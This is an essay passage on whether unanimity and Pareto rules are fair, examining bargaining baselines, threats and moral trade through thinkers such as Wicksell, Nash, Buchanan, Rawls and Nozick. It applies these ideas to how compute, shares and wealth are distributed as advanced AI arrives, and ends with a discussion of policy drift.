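Caring about others can also create mutual gains. In S = (6, 3, 1), a pure transfer from A or B to C cannot pass if everyone cares only about his own share. Suppose instead that A and B each value every unit that reaches C at 0.6. If only A gives 1 unit, he loses 1 and gains 0.6, so he is worse off. If A and B each give 1, C receives 2, and each donor loses 1 and gains 1.2. The shares become (5, 2, 3), and all three prefer this to S.

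Harold Hochman and James Rodgers made this argument in *Pareto Optimal Redistribution* (1969). It answers the charge that a unanimity rule can never help the poor. But the donors decide how much the poor receive. If A and B valued C's units at 0.4, C would stay at 1.

The example also shows why A and B may not give voluntarily. Each would rather the other paid alone, because he would then gain 0.6 at no cost. *Moral public goods are a big deal*, by the research organisation Forethought, credits Milton Friedman with first identifying this problem. It uses the term "moral public good" for something that many people want for moral reasons.

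Forethought imagines a million people who each own a distant galaxy and can fill it with either simulated copies of themselves or something everyone values, such as flourishing civilisations. Each person values a galaxy of their own copies at 1,000 and a galaxy of the shared good at 1, and doesn't care about other people's copies. If everyone acts alone, each chooses copies and gets 1,000, but if everyone chooses the shared good, each gets 1,000,000 without anyone becoming less selfish.

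But a person who keeps his copies while the rest contribute gets 999,999 + 1,000 = 1,000,999. If every owner has a veto, nobody wants the deal to fail, but everyone has a reason to ask for an exemption, like the neighbours who held up the well. Forethought at first hoped that very capable AI would make voluntary contracts work, but concluded that free-riding is surprisingly hard to escape. It tentatively favours spreading power widely and letting a government tax people for shared goods they vote for, which overrules those who vote no.

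The gain depends on how many people take part and on the form of their preferences. If people valued copies of themselves 5 billion times as much as the shared good, at least 5 billion of them would have to join before the deal was worthwhile. If their values had nothing in common, they would have no deal to make. People who always spend a fixed share of their wealth on each kind of good would not spend more on the shared one because others matched their contributions.

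### Can the objectors be compensated?

B blocks X because it would lose 1 overall, as its income would rise by 1 but its disapproval would make it worse off by 2. A and C would each gain 1, so they could pay B 0.5 each and everyone would be at least as well off as before. They can fully compensate B as long as its loss from disapproval is no more than 3. Beyond that, X does more harm than good, if disapproval counts as harm.

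Payments also let the street of grey houses change. If each owner gains 3 from a bright house and the eleventh neighbour minds each one at 1, the owners can pay him to accept them. All 1,024 streets were Pareto-optimal only because nobody could make such payments. If payments are easy and everyone has a price, only the street with the highest total value, counting everyone's disapproval, is Pareto-optimal.

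Payments will probably not be easy, because the objectors may be numerous and scattered. They can also exaggerate a dislike of bright paint more easily than a loss of income, since lost income leaves some evidence.

Some objectors would also refuse any payment, because they would see it as a bribe to tolerate a wrong. In *Sacred Bounds on Rational Resolution of Violent Political Conflict* (2007), Jeremy Ginges, Scott Atran, Douglas Medin and Khalil Shikaki studied this by presenting hypothetical peace deals to Israeli settlers, Palestinian refugees and Palestinian students. The deals required a compromise over something many participants held sacred, such as land or the refugees' right of return. Some participants saw the deal alone, others saw it with an added material benefit, and a third group saw a version in which the other side also gave up something it held sacred.

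Among people who held the issue sacred, the material offer increased violent opposition to the deal, and the other side's symbolic concession reduced it. They were reacting to imaginary deals in one bitter conflict, so the results don't show how common such refusals are in ordinary politics, but they do show that a larger offer can make agreement less likely. A group whose members all have vetoes could not win over such an objector by offering more, though some groups ask objectors to stand aside.

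### Trading moral concessions

The symbolic concessions worked where money failed, which suggests that people might trade on moral grounds. The philosopher Toby Ord called this "moral trade" in a 2015 paper of that name. Suppose one person thinks it is wrong to eat meat and another thinks that people in rich countries should give more to the poor. If the first starts donating and the second stops eating meat, both think the world is better, though neither has changed his mind. Each has to trust that the other will keep the promise and would not have done the same thing anyway.

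Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, considers such trades on a very large scale. Suppose one group wants a pleasant, recognisably human future in the Milky Way, and another wants as much happiness as possible anywhere. If they begin with equal claims to every galaxy, the first can take the Milky Way and the second all the others, and both get almost everything they want. Groups can also share resources when one use suits both. A group that values only bliss and one that values mainly wisdom might create a society of people who are both blissful and wise.

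Moorhouse and MacAskill are less hopeful about views that are linear in resources, meaning that every extra galaxy is worth as much as the last. Suppose two groups with such views each control half of all resources and can achieve half of what they want alone. Even if they found a use of resources that was almost perfect by both standards, each would go from half of what it wants to nearly all of it, so trade could at most double what they get. Usually no such use will exist. For example, two groups that worship different gods may have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist, even if they agree that worship is important.

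Linear views may also become more common as people grow richer. People who have satisfied their ordinary wants will spend the rest of their money on whatever they never tire of, such as collecting galaxies. The same bargaining process could therefore produce easy compromises now but few once people are immensely rich. Some gains would still be possible. Forethought's million galaxy owners also have linear views, but they gain a thousandfold because they share a goal.

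Moorhouse and MacAskill still think that trade is the most likely way to reach a future that is nearly as good as possible, though they warn that threats could destroy much of the value. In Forethought's *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, MacAskill guesses that, if humanity survives, the expected value of the future is only about 5 to 10 per cent of the best achievable.

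### Calabresi's shortcut

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi reached a similar conclusion about the Pareto test in *The Pointlessness of Pareto* (1991), without assuming that anyone disapproves of anyone else. He treated transaction costs as being as real as the cost of bricks or labour. If a change would benefit someone and harm nobody after all these costs, people have every reason to have made it already. The remaining changes either harm someone or cost more to arrange than they are worth. The Pareto test therefore approves almost nothing that people haven't already done, and anyone who wants further change has to explain why some people should lose by it.

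By Calabresi's reasoning, the well that the ten neighbours failed to build would not have been an improvement, because bargaining over it would have used up the gain.

The argument's weak step is its assumption that people have already found and taken every gain. The neighbours may not have thought of requiring only nine signatures. Calabresi accepted that new ideas and inventions widen what is possible, but he thought they almost always create losers too. That is often true of inventions, since a new machine puts someone out of business, but it is less convincing for a better way of bargaining, where the only loss may be a chance to hold out that would have gained nobody anything.

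If Calabresi is right about why gains go unclaimed, lower bargaining costs would uncover more of them. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect very capable AI negotiators to make the costs of a deal tiny compared with its benefits. That would help the ten neighbours. It would also help A and C find the 1 unit that buys B's consent to X, but not if B refused to be paid.

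## What entitles the starting point to its special place?

Knut Wicksell wanted taxpayers to have a veto, but he did not think people's holdings deserved protection merely because they already had them. He wrote that "justice in taxation tacitly presupposes justice in the existing distribution of property and income". If a family owns a valley because an ancestor stole it, a rule that lets the family refuse any tax also protects its hold on stolen land.

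Wicksell wanted an unjust distribution corrected before his unanimity rule applied. Thomas mentions Wicksell's proposal for confiscatory inheritance taxes, which he expected to level people's opportunities, and Filoso adds taxes on wealth and a land reform aimed at unearned rents. Wicksell thought requiring the consent of the people who stood to lose by such changes would be asking too much, so the changes could be made over their objections.

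According to Shibata's *Separating and Combining Fiscal Functions* (2005), Wicksell's remark led the economist Richard Musgrave to propose two separate procedures. A qualified majority would first redistribute income, and parliament would then vote on public goods by unanimity. Shibata objects that the two are hard to separate because public spending itself changes what people earn. His example is a ferry crew that opposes a bridge. Suppose the bridge is worth 5 more to the crew than their share of the tax but costs them 8 in lost fares, while everyone else gains 12. The crew will veto it, but if the same bill also pays them 4, they gain 1, the others gain 8, and it passes. Paying them the 4 in an earlier, separate vote would not work, since the bridge would still leave them 3 worse off.

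People may consent to some redistribution through packages like this, but only when there is a gain to share, so such packages cannot be used to take the valley from the family.

### What a head start is worth

The starting point shapes the result even when bargaining costs nothing and nobody bluffs. In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed a solution for two bargainers, which extends to larger groups. It depends on what the parties can achieve together and on the disagreement point, which is what each gets if the talks fail. Nash showed that a few reasonable conditions, such as wasting nothing and treating parties in identical positions alike, single out the agreement that maximises the product of the parties' gains over the disagreement point.

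In the example of A, B and C, proposal Y is worth 18 in total and S = (6, 3, 1) is worth 10, so there is a gain of 8 to divide. If the parties can transfer payoffs to each other, the product of their gains is largest when each gains 8/3, or about 2.7. (The product is then about 19, compared with 16 for gains of 4, 2 and 2.) The parties end up at about (8.7, 5.7, 3.7) from S and at about (4.7, 6.7, 6.7) from S' = (2, 4, 4).

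A does 4 better from S than from S', exactly the difference in A's initial holdings. The economist Kenneth Arrow makes the same point about markets in a paper on Robert Nozick: trade may be perfectly efficient, but the final distribution depends on the initial one. Tax outcomes also depend on the starting point. In *Just Lindahl Taxation*, Anich and Van Essen (2025) note that Lindahl's ideal tax prices leave nobody worse off and waste nothing, yet it is easy to construct cases in which the result seems unjust.

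Equal gains are only one possible outcome. From S, any division of the 18 that gives A at least 6, B at least 3 and C at least 1 would pass an honest vote, including (6, 3, 9), which puts C ahead. But being poorer tends to weaken a party's bargaining position. Suppose each party cares about percentage increases, so that going from 1 to 2 means as much to C as going from 6 to 12 means to A. Nash's solution from S is then about (9.1, 5.7, 3.2), where C gains the least because it needs the deal most.

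The size of the gain also matters. If the parties could reach a total of 1,000, equal gains would give them 336, 333 and 331, and it would hardly matter who had started with 6. If they care about percentage gains instead, they get about 382, 336 and 281, and A's lead over C grows from 5 units to about 100. All these figures assume that A and B need C's consent. If they could produce the gain without C, they would have no reason to share it with C.

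### Threats

So far, failed talks have left everyone where they started. A party that can make failure worse for the others can get better terms.

Suppose that at S' = (2, 4, 4) A can destroy everything B and C hold, losing 1 itself. If A threatens to do this unless they agree, the disagreement point becomes (1, 0, 0). Agreement is now worth 17 more in total than failure, so each party gains about 5.7 and the result is (6.7, 5.7, 5.7). The threat moves A from last place to first without being carried out. Under this solution, a threat improves A's result whenever carrying it out would make A lose less than the average loss of the three parties.

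B and C might not believe A's threat, since A would only be hurting itself by attacking after the talks fail. Nash dealt with this in a 1953 paper by assuming that the players bind themselves in advance to carry out their threats. Real parties need some way to bind themselves, such as a valuable reputation that they would lose by backing down.

Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* describes how an extortionist can exploit someone's moral concerns. If Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't, she can threaten to mistreat a great many of them unless he hands over resources. Whether or not he gives in, Bob will probably think the world is worse than if she had never been involved. Moorhouse and MacAskill are not sure that everyone would accept a legal system that reliably prevented such threats, and under a unanimity rule Alice could veto it.

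A ban on threats also needs a baseline. In his 1969 essay *Coercion*, Nozick imagined an owner who beats his slave every day and one morning proposes to skip the beating if the slave does as he asks. The proposal is an offer if the baseline is an ordinary day, but a threat if the baseline is how people ought to treat each other.

### Property as a peace treaty

Filoso observes that Buchanan kept Wicksell's requirement of consent but dropped Wicksell's requirement that the starting distribution be just. In *The Limits of Liberty* (1975), Buchanan started instead from the distribution that would emerge without any law. Without law, people divide their effort among producing things, taking them from others and guarding what they have, until more taking or guarding is no longer worth the effort. He called the result the natural distribution.

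Suppose Robinson and Friday could each produce 10 in peace. Because Robinson raids and Friday spends much of his time on guard, Robinson ends up with 9 and Friday with 3. If they agree to stop, they have 8 more to share, and an equal split of that gain gives them 13 and 7. Since each now produces 10, Friday must hand over 3. *Justifications for Redistribution* (2018) cites Buchanan on such side payments, which may be necessary before everyone will accept a common set of rules. On this view, redistribution secures social peace, and in this case it goes from the weaker man to the stronger.

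Buchanan also expected people to compare what they hold with what they would get if everyone bargained again. If Friday becomes as strong as Robinson, so that fighting would now leave each of them with 6, a new agreement would give them 10 each. Robinson consents to a cut from 13 to 10 because the default has moved and refusing risks leaving him with 6. If Friday instead grows weaker, so that fighting would leave Robinson with 10 and Friday with 1, Friday will consent to a new agreement that cuts his share from 7 to 5.5.

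This is plausible as a prediction about which arrangements will last, but much weaker as a justification, because a person's rights shrink as he becomes less able to defend them, which is when he needs them most. It is also hard to apply. Nobody knows what today's shareholders and tenants would hold in a world without law, and much of their wealth, such as patents and bank deposits, could not exist there. Buchanan answered that reform has to start from here because there is nowhere else to start. That is true, but reform can start from the existing distribution without giving its beneficiaries a veto.

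John Rawls rejected this approach in *A Theory of Justice* (1971), writing that "to each according to his threat advantage is not a conception of justice". He discussed a case from a 1955 lecture by the philosopher Richard Braithwaite, in which Luke, a pianist, and Matthew, a trumpeter, are neighbors who can hear each other play. Matthew prefers both playing at once to silence, while Luke prefers silence. Failing to agree would therefore hurt Luke more, and Braithwaite's calculation gave Matthew 26 evenings and Luke 17. Rawls did not think Matthew's tolerance for noise entitled him to the larger share.

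Rawls wanted people to choose the basic rules of society as if they did not know their wealth, talents or social position. He argued that they would accept economic inequalities only if these benefited the worst off. Dworkin objected that a hypothetical contract is not a contract at all, so it binds nobody. People also disagree about what the parties would choose. Between (8, 6, 4) and (5, 5, 5), Rawls's reasoning favours (5, 5, 5), because its smallest share is larger. The economist John Harsanyi, who had used a similar device before Rawls, thought that rational parties would maximise the average, which favours (8, 6, 4). Rawls can reply that imagining the choice is only a way of working out what is fair. His argument then depends on its reasons for calling an arrangement fair, since nobody has actually consented.

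### How people came by what they have

Nozick argues in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) that ownership depends on history. A person is entitled to something if he acquired it justly when nobody owned it, or if someone entitled to it gave or sold it to him. *What Does Wilt Chamberlain Owe to Society* (2026) defends Nozick's best-known example. Everyone starts with an equal share of money, which Nozick assumes to be just. A million basketball fans then each pay 25 cents to watch Chamberlain, who ends up with $250,000 more than his equal share. The fans chose to pay, and the government could preserve the original distribution only by constantly interfering with such choices. The article concludes that there is still no rationale for redistribution.

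The example does not support so broad a conclusion, because it assumes a just starting point and shows only what may follow from one. A fortune that began with conquest or slavery cannot be defended this way, as Nozick acknowledged. He suggested that because people can rarely trace old wrongs, a rough way to put them right might be to organise society to help its worst-off group as much as possible. He thought this might justify a more extensive state for a time.

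The philosopher G. A. Cohen questioned the first step, where someone takes what nobody owns. Nozick allows this if it leaves others no worse off than if the thing had stayed open to everyone. In *Self-Ownership, Freedom, and Equality* (1995), Cohen asked why that should be the comparison. He imagined Able, who can farm, and Infirm, who cannot. If Able may fence off the land, Infirm depends on his charity. But if they own the land jointly, Able needs Infirm's consent to plant anything and has to give him a share of the crop. Neither arrangement lets anyone take another's property without consent, but Infirm can use his veto to get food only if it covers the use of the land.

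The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in *Lochner's Legacy* (1987) that courts often hide this choice of baseline. In *Lochner v. New York* (1905), the US Supreme Court struck down a limit on bakers' working hours. On Sunstein's reading, the judges treated the hours and wages agreed under existing property and contract law as natural and the new limit as interference. But legislatures and courts had made the existing law too. In 1937 the Court upheld a minimum wage and described the absence of one as in effect a subsidy to unscrupulous employers. Whether a minimum wage takes money from employers or ends a subsidy depends on the baseline. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy accordingly includes a baseline in its account of redistribution.

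Sunstein's history is open to dispute, since the legal historian David Bernstein has argued that the Court of that period accepted many departures from the old common law. A more serious problem is that if every baseline is a choice, so is any replacement. Sunstein's argument stops defenders of the status quo from claiming to be neutral, but they can still defend it on other grounds, such as people's reliance on it. Critics still have to defend an alternative.

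### Whose consent would a new baseline need?

The most obvious alternatives are equal shares and a guaranteed minimum. The table shows what happens if the parties adopt a baseline and then divide the gain from Y equally.

| Baseline | Holdings before the bargain | Holdings after it | Who would lose by moving there from S |
|---|---|---|---|
| S | (6, 3, 1) | (8.7, 5.7, 3.7) | Nobody |
| S' | (2, 4, 4) | (4.7, 6.7, 6.7) | A loses 4 |
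| Equal shares | (3.3, 3.3, 3.3) | (6, 6, 6) | A loses 2.7 |
| Minimum of 3, paid by A | (4, 3, 3) | (6.7, 5.7, 5.7) | A loses 2 |

A would veto every move away from S if the parties voted on the baseline alone. But if they voted on a baseline together with Y, as Shibata recommends for the bridge, an honest unanimous vote could approve either the guaranteed minimum, which would raise A from 6 to 6.7, or equal shares, which would leave A at 6. A might still object, because it can get 8.7 by insisting on S as the disagreement point, and its veto lets it hold out for that.

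Even the package would fail without a large gain to share. If Y were worth only 12, equal shares would leave everyone with 4, and A would refuse.

Each alternative also has problems. To hand out equal shares, someone has to decide whether they go to people, households or countries, and whether children born next year get one. A guaranteed minimum changes less and takes less from A, but people will disagree about its level, and it leaves unjust fortunes above that level largely intact. A hypothetical fair agreement would probably give A, B and C 6 each, since people who did not know which of the three they were would have no reason to gamble when the total is 18 however they divide it. Rawls and Harsanyi disagree about what such people would choose once the total depends on the division.

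Giving everyone a veto over the choice of baseline does not solve the problem, because that vote also needs a default. If the default were S, B and C would vote for equal shares and A would refuse. If it were S', each would vote the other way. If Musgrave's qualified majority were two thirds, it could overrule A and adopt equal shares from S, but not from S', where only A would favor them.

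## What distribution of power would be the default when advanced AI arrives?

If people cannot agree on a fairer baseline, they will bargain over the future from whatever they hold when advanced AI arrives. Nobody knows when that will be, but people's holdings in 2025 and 2026 are the best available guide.

### Computing power

Developers train and run AI systems on specialised chips. The research organisation Epoch AI compares chip holdings in equivalents of Nvidia's H100 chip. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned over 70 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, and that Google alone owned about a quarter. The five companies' share was 63 per cent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*.

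Chinese companies owned just over 5 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. That figure leaves out smuggled chips and computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad, but Epoch AI doubts that smuggling could come close to closing the gap with American companies. The figures count chips by the owner's nationality, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that American companies often build data centres in other countries. The host governments could seize those data centres in a crisis.

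The companies that build the most advanced AI often rent their chips. OpenAI and Anthropic own very few of the chips they use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power five leading developers, all American-owned, used in December 2025.

| Developer | H100 equivalents | 90% range | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | A nonprofit foundation |
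| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Google's parent, Alphabet |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | Its seven co-founders |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Meta |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | SpaceX |

Together they used about 6 million, or roughly 30 per cent of the world's total. Google and Meta use many of their other chips to choose advertisements and recommend content. They could switch these chips to more advanced AI if it became valuable enough, so chip owners may have a stronger bargaining position than the table suggests.

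### Shares and votes

Owning part of an AI laboratory does not necessarily bring control over it. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, at a price that valued the company at $1.5 trillion. Amazon holds 14.6 per cent and Google 13.4 per cent, all without votes (Lichtenberg, *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO*, 2026). The co-founders keep control through one special share, held by a company they set up. A preliminary filing gave that company 50.1 per cent of the votes (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%*, 2026). Zvi Mowshowitz concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that will run Anthropic once enough founders have left (*Anthropic Files Its S-1*, 2026).

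OpenAI's nonprofit foundation received a 26 per cent stake when the company restructured in October 2025, according to Ámbito's *Microsoft generó u$s10.000 millones con OpenAI en un trimestre*. Its holdings were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). The foundation made about $41 million in grants that year, or 0.02 per cent of that value.

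A party can also have power over a laboratory without any votes. Anthropic has promised to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google by July 2033 and $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036, whether or not it uses the computing capacity. Lichtenberg reports that Anthropic warns in its prospectus that these suppliers may put their own computing needs first. The American government has still more power. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2025) notes in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* that the government can stop companies from selling a product, and can use the Defense Production Act to make them fill its orders first.

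### Wealth and force

Economists measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same and close to 1 when one person has everything. Bostrom cites a figure of 0.89 for the world's wealth in 2022, and a 2023 report that the richest 1 per cent own almost half of it. *Capital in the 22nd Century*, by the economist Philip Trammell and Patel, gives coefficients of 0.42 for income and 0.75 for wealth in the United States in late 2025. About a quarter of Americans had no wealth or owed more than they owned, and 42 per cent held no shares in 2022.

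Inequality between countries is also large. In 2025 the United States had 4.2 per cent of the world's people and 26 per cent of its output at market exchange rates, or about 15 per cent after adjusting for price differences between countries.

Military power is distributed differently. Nine countries have nuclear weapons. The United States and Russia hold most of the warheads, and Russia has no leading AI laboratory. A nuclear-armed country with few chips can therefore still do great harm to everyone else if talks break down. Advanced AI could change this by helping with military planning, drones, cyberattacks and weapons research. Bostrom also expects a large enough gap in economic development to lead to a gap in military power.

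### Why these holdings could matter more than earlier ones

Workers have always been able to withhold their labour. In the discussion *What remains scarce after AGI*, Imas and Trammell (2026) point out that wages have stayed at about 60 per cent of income despite the automation since the Industrial Revolution. Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argue that this happened because machines needed people to run them. Each new machine made workers scarcer, which raised wages and lowered the return on the next machine.

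The strength of this effect depends on the elasticity of substitution, *σ*, which measures how easily firms replace labour with capital, meaning machines, buildings and software. If capital per worker grows by a factor of *k*, the ratio of capital income to labour income is multiplied by *k*^(1 − 1/*σ*). Suppose labour earns 60 per cent of income and capital per worker grows a hundredfold. Labour's share then rises to 99 per cent if *σ* is 0.5 and falls to 13 per cent if *σ* is 2.

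In the second case, output would be 21 times as large and wages 4.6 times as high, so workers would not be poor. But in the same model, a strike by every worker would cut output by only 24 per cent, compared with 84 per cent before the growth in capital. With full automation, a strike would not reduce output at all.

People would then depend on what they owned. Suppose two families have equal fortunes that earn 20 per cent a year. If one reinvests 90 per cent of its income and the other reinvests 50 per cent, their fortunes grow by 18 and 10 per cent a year, and after 30 years the first is about eight times as large as the second. Today, higher wages would offset some of that divergence, and entrepreneurs without inherited money would build new fortunes. Trammell and Patel think both effects would largely disappear, and that without heavy redistribution the people who were richest at the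 transition, or their heirs, would eventually own nearly everything.

The kind of property people own would matter too. The poorer half of Americans hold about half their wealth in housing, and an ordinary house doesn't help make chips or robots. Poor countries would lose their main way of catching up, which has been to import machines for workers who have too few. Trammell and Patel expect each country's income per person to stay roughly proportional to the capital per person it started with.

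In *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, Rudolf Laine (2024) worries more about what happens to people as a whole than about inequality between them. He argues that if AI does the work, society has less incentive to care about humans, and those who already have power become more effective and harder to dislodge.

Critics dispute the assumptions behind these forecasts. Albrecht's *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* notes that most estimates of the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor are well below 1. Trammell and Patel accept this about the past but argue that sufficiently capable AI would raise the elasticity. Historical estimates can't settle whether it would. Even if it did, people may keep paying for work because a person does it. Ben Thompson, of the newsletter Stratechery, points out that people found new kinds of valuable work after farm work declined.

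According to Slashdot's *Stratechery Pushes Back on AI Capital Dystopia Predictions*, Thompson sees a contradiction in supposing that AI becomes all-powerful while property law stays the same. *How much of their original capital did the French nobility retain* raises a similar doubt with the question of how wealth fared in the French Revolution. Someone might seize today's holdings by force or use complicated laws to take them legally.

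This objection is strong against the prediction that today's shareholders will end up controlling the world, but the starting point matters just as much. If courts stop protecting shares, power will depend on who can give orders to the AI systems, the data centres and the army. Share ownership would still describe the status quo, but a much smaller group might decide what happens if talks fail.

### Is this a legitimate place to start?

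Bostrom gives the most developed case for building on existing property. Under his "open global investment" model, one or more companies develop advanced AI within rules set by governments, and people and governments around the world can buy shares. He thinks existing property law may hold up better under strain than a newly created institution. Foreign investors would also have a reason to protect the companies, and rival countries might feel less need to race.

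He compares this with a project owned by the American state. If 4.2 per cent of humanity had equal shares in AI and everyone else had none, the Gini coefficient would be 1 − 0.042, or about 0.96. He puts the coefficient for ownership of the world's shares at 0.90 to 0.92, so open investment would be slightly less unequal. Taxes on the companies' profits would reduce inequality further.

That comparison is fair for money but not very informative about control. Bostrom would like voting rights to be widely distributed, but when people bought Anthropic shares in November 2026, its founders had already secured control.

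Bostrom describes his model as "basically the status quo", but the full version would give an AI company's shareholders more protection than they have now. The American government can currently impose special taxes on such a company or nationalise it, and under the full version it would promise to do neither. Someone who defends existing holdings because they are lawful has to accept that the government's power to tax them is lawful too.

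The case against starting from current holdings is that they owe a great deal to history and luck. Amazon and Google had invested about $51 billion in Anthropic by the time it went public, and Lichtenberg estimates their paper gain at roughly $260 billion. They took a real risk, but most people never had the chance to. Everyone is also exposed to the dangers of a race between laboratories that hardly anyone voted for. One reader of *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* rejected giving the universe to a company head or a president and hoping for scraps, and would accept open investment only with conditions, including regulation.

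Bostrom responds to the worry about scraps by pointing out that, if AI leads to the settlement of space, a person who owned 1,000 galaxies could provide everyone alive with 10 solar systems by giving away 0.1 per cent. That level of generosity is plausible, since Forethought estimated in 2025 that billionaires gave away about $50 billion a year, or 0.3 per cent of the roughly $16 trillion they owned. But Bostrom concedes that such riches may never come, and that many people care about their position relative to others. The recipients would also have no say in what the donor did with the other 999 galaxies.

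A third position is to redistribute first and bargain afterwards, as Wicksell wanted. Trammell and Patel favour a steeply progressive global tax on capital, with especially heavy taxes on large inheritances. They think redistribution could become easier as long as democracy lasts, because governments would no longer need to let people keep high earnings to encourage hard work.

Their main worry is that capital would move to avoid the tax. If capital earns 5 per cent a year and investors put all new investment in the country with the lower tax, that country will have twice as much capital as an initially equal rival in about a decade. If capital earns 100 per cent, this takes at most a year. A tax that one country could manage today might therefore need worldwide agreement later, and any government that gained from being a tax haven could refuse.

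Redistributing control is another possibility. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* proposes a joint project, modelled on the satellite organisation Intelsat, that would have a monopoly on developing AGI and would avoid locking in major decisions where possible. Bostrom doubts that the governments and investors who now hold power would agree to an international project in time. His model requires them to give up less, so it is more practical but leaves more of their advantage in place.

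### An early bargain and a late one

Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that the date of a bargain matters partly because power shifts over time, as it would if workers lost the ability to strike. The date also matters because, they expect, compromise will become harder once people are very rich.

Suppose Ann and Bert have to divide 1,000 units of future wealth. Ann mostly wants a comfortable life, so her first 10 units are worth 10 each to her and each further unit is worth 0.01. Bert wants to fill the universe with flourishing civilisations, and each unit is worth 1 to him. If both start with nothing, Nash's solution, which maximises the product of their gains, gives Ann 10 units and Bert 990. Ann gets 91 per cent of the value she would get from having everything, and Bert gets 99 per cent.

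Now suppose Ann already has her 10 units when she and Bert meet to divide the other 990. She has only weak wishes left, but Nash's solution ignores whose wishes are stronger. Making all of Ann's gains a hundred times smaller also makes the product of their gains a hundred times smaller for every possible division, so the same division still gives the largest product, and they split the 990 equally. By her own measure, Ann is about 5 per cent better off than under the early bargain, while Bert gets half as much as he did under it.

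This favours bargaining early, at least for people with ambitions like Bert's. But if Ann bargains early, she gives away 99 per cent of the future while she is poor, and her grandchildren may regret it. If she waits, she will ask for more, but she may have nothing left that Bert needs. Only a rule that requires her consent would then oblige him to offer her anything.

### Parties without a seat

Ann's grandchildren have no vote in either bargain, and neither do people who will exist only if the living choose a particular future. A trustee could speak for future people, but would first have to decide which ones. A plan that creates many more lives would have different people to approve of it or object to it than a plan that creates fewer but happier ones.

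Moorhouse and MacAskill observe that groups who suffered discrimination won better treatment partly by protesting, striking and persuading others. Chickens cannot do this, and people slaughter about 200 million of them a day. Digital minds, meaning conscious or otherwise morally important beings that run on computers, might be able to speak, but this might not help them, because their designers could build them never to complain and even to enjoy their servitude. The consent of such a mind would reflect only what its designer had chosen.

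Giving digital minds a vote would be dangerous because whoever owned the chips could manufacture voters. Under majority rule, owners would need to make enough of them to outnumber everyone else, but under unanimity, they could block any change they disliked by making a single mind that would veto it.

People who care about these absent parties can bargain on their behalf. Moorhouse and MacAskill expect that if improving the lives of digital minds costs little, a minority who care about them could pay everyone else to do it. The same approach could help people in poor countries, who would have votes but little to bargain with. Bostrom suggests that governments, charities and religious organisations could buy shares in AI companies for them. But Anthropic's share price of $83 in November 2026 already reflected much of what investors expected AI to earn.

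## Is doing nothing neutral when the world is changing?

A veto can keep a group's rules the same while the world around them changes. Suppose a law sets a minimum wage of 10 an hour, and employers can veto any amendment. If prices rise by 3 per cent a year and the law stays the same, after 20 years the wage will buy only what 5.54 bought at the start. The employers get this pay cut without having to propose it or win a vote.

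Keeping things as they are could mean keeping the text of this law, which sets the wage at 10 an hour. An ordinary veto protects only the text. Keeping things as they are could also mean keeping the law's effect, which would require raising the wage to about 18 as prices rise, or keeping the conditions legislators had in mind when they wrote the law, such as stable prices.

A group can protect some of a rule's effects by writing a formula into its text. Many countries, for example, link unemployment and pension benefits to inflation. But a formula works only for effects that people can measure, and under a unanimity rule everyone has to accept it first. Protecting the conditions the rule operates in would be far more drastic, because any one person could then stop an invention or a shift in trade that made an old rule work differently.

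### Rules that change without a vote

The political scientist Jacob Hacker calls this process "drift". In *Privatizing Risk without Privatizing the Welfare State* (Hacker 2004), he defines it as a change in the operation or effect of a policy without a significant change in its structure. He refers readers to Rae, who wrote about "utility drift" in 1975.

Hacker's main example is the Employee Retirement Income Security Act, an American law of 1974. It dealt mostly with pensions, but a little-noticed clause exempted health plans from state regulation if employers paid the medical claims themselves. At the time, most plans came from insurers who pooled the risks of many companies. Large companies rushed to pay their own workers' claims, which freed them from state rules and from sharing the cost of other firms' sick employees. Small firms could not safely do the same, and insurers became more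 eager to get rid of expensive customers. To keep this arrangement, large employers only had to stop Congress from revising the clause, which they did fairly easily.

Between 1979 and 1998, the share of workers with health insurance from their own employer fell from 66 to 54 per cent. Among the lowest-paid fifth, it fell from almost 42 to just over 26 per cent. Hacker thinks the main cause was that medical costs rose much faster than wages, so the clause explains only part of the decline. But when reformers tried to extend coverage in the early 1990s, their opponents needed only to defeat the bill. Researchers who measure change by counting new laws, as many did when they tested the theory of veto players, would record no change.

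Drift is not always deliberate, and Hacker warns against assuming that a policy ought to adapt whenever circumstances change. Whether a policy has drifted also depends on its purpose. If a legislator voted for the minimum wage because he expected inflation to erode it, the erosion is what he intended. Drift can also meet opposition. Galvin and Hacker argue that it creates new interests and alliances that respond to the disruption, although its effects also limit what these groups can do.

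### When no agreement means the old agreement

In West Germany, members of a joint programme had a veto and used it to keep an outdated policy. From 1969 the federal government and the states (*Länder*) planned and financed regional aid together. They agreed on economic criteria, and most of the money went to areas along the eastern border and to other places with little industry. After the 1974 recession, unemployment in some old industrial regions became much worse than in many of the rural areas that received aid. The industrial regions had been too prosperous to qualify, and the states could not agree to redirect the money. The federal government paid for extra programmes for areas that depended on cars, steel and shipbuilding, while the old subsidies continued. Regions were soon competing to attract firms with subsidies again, which the original programme was meant to prevent.

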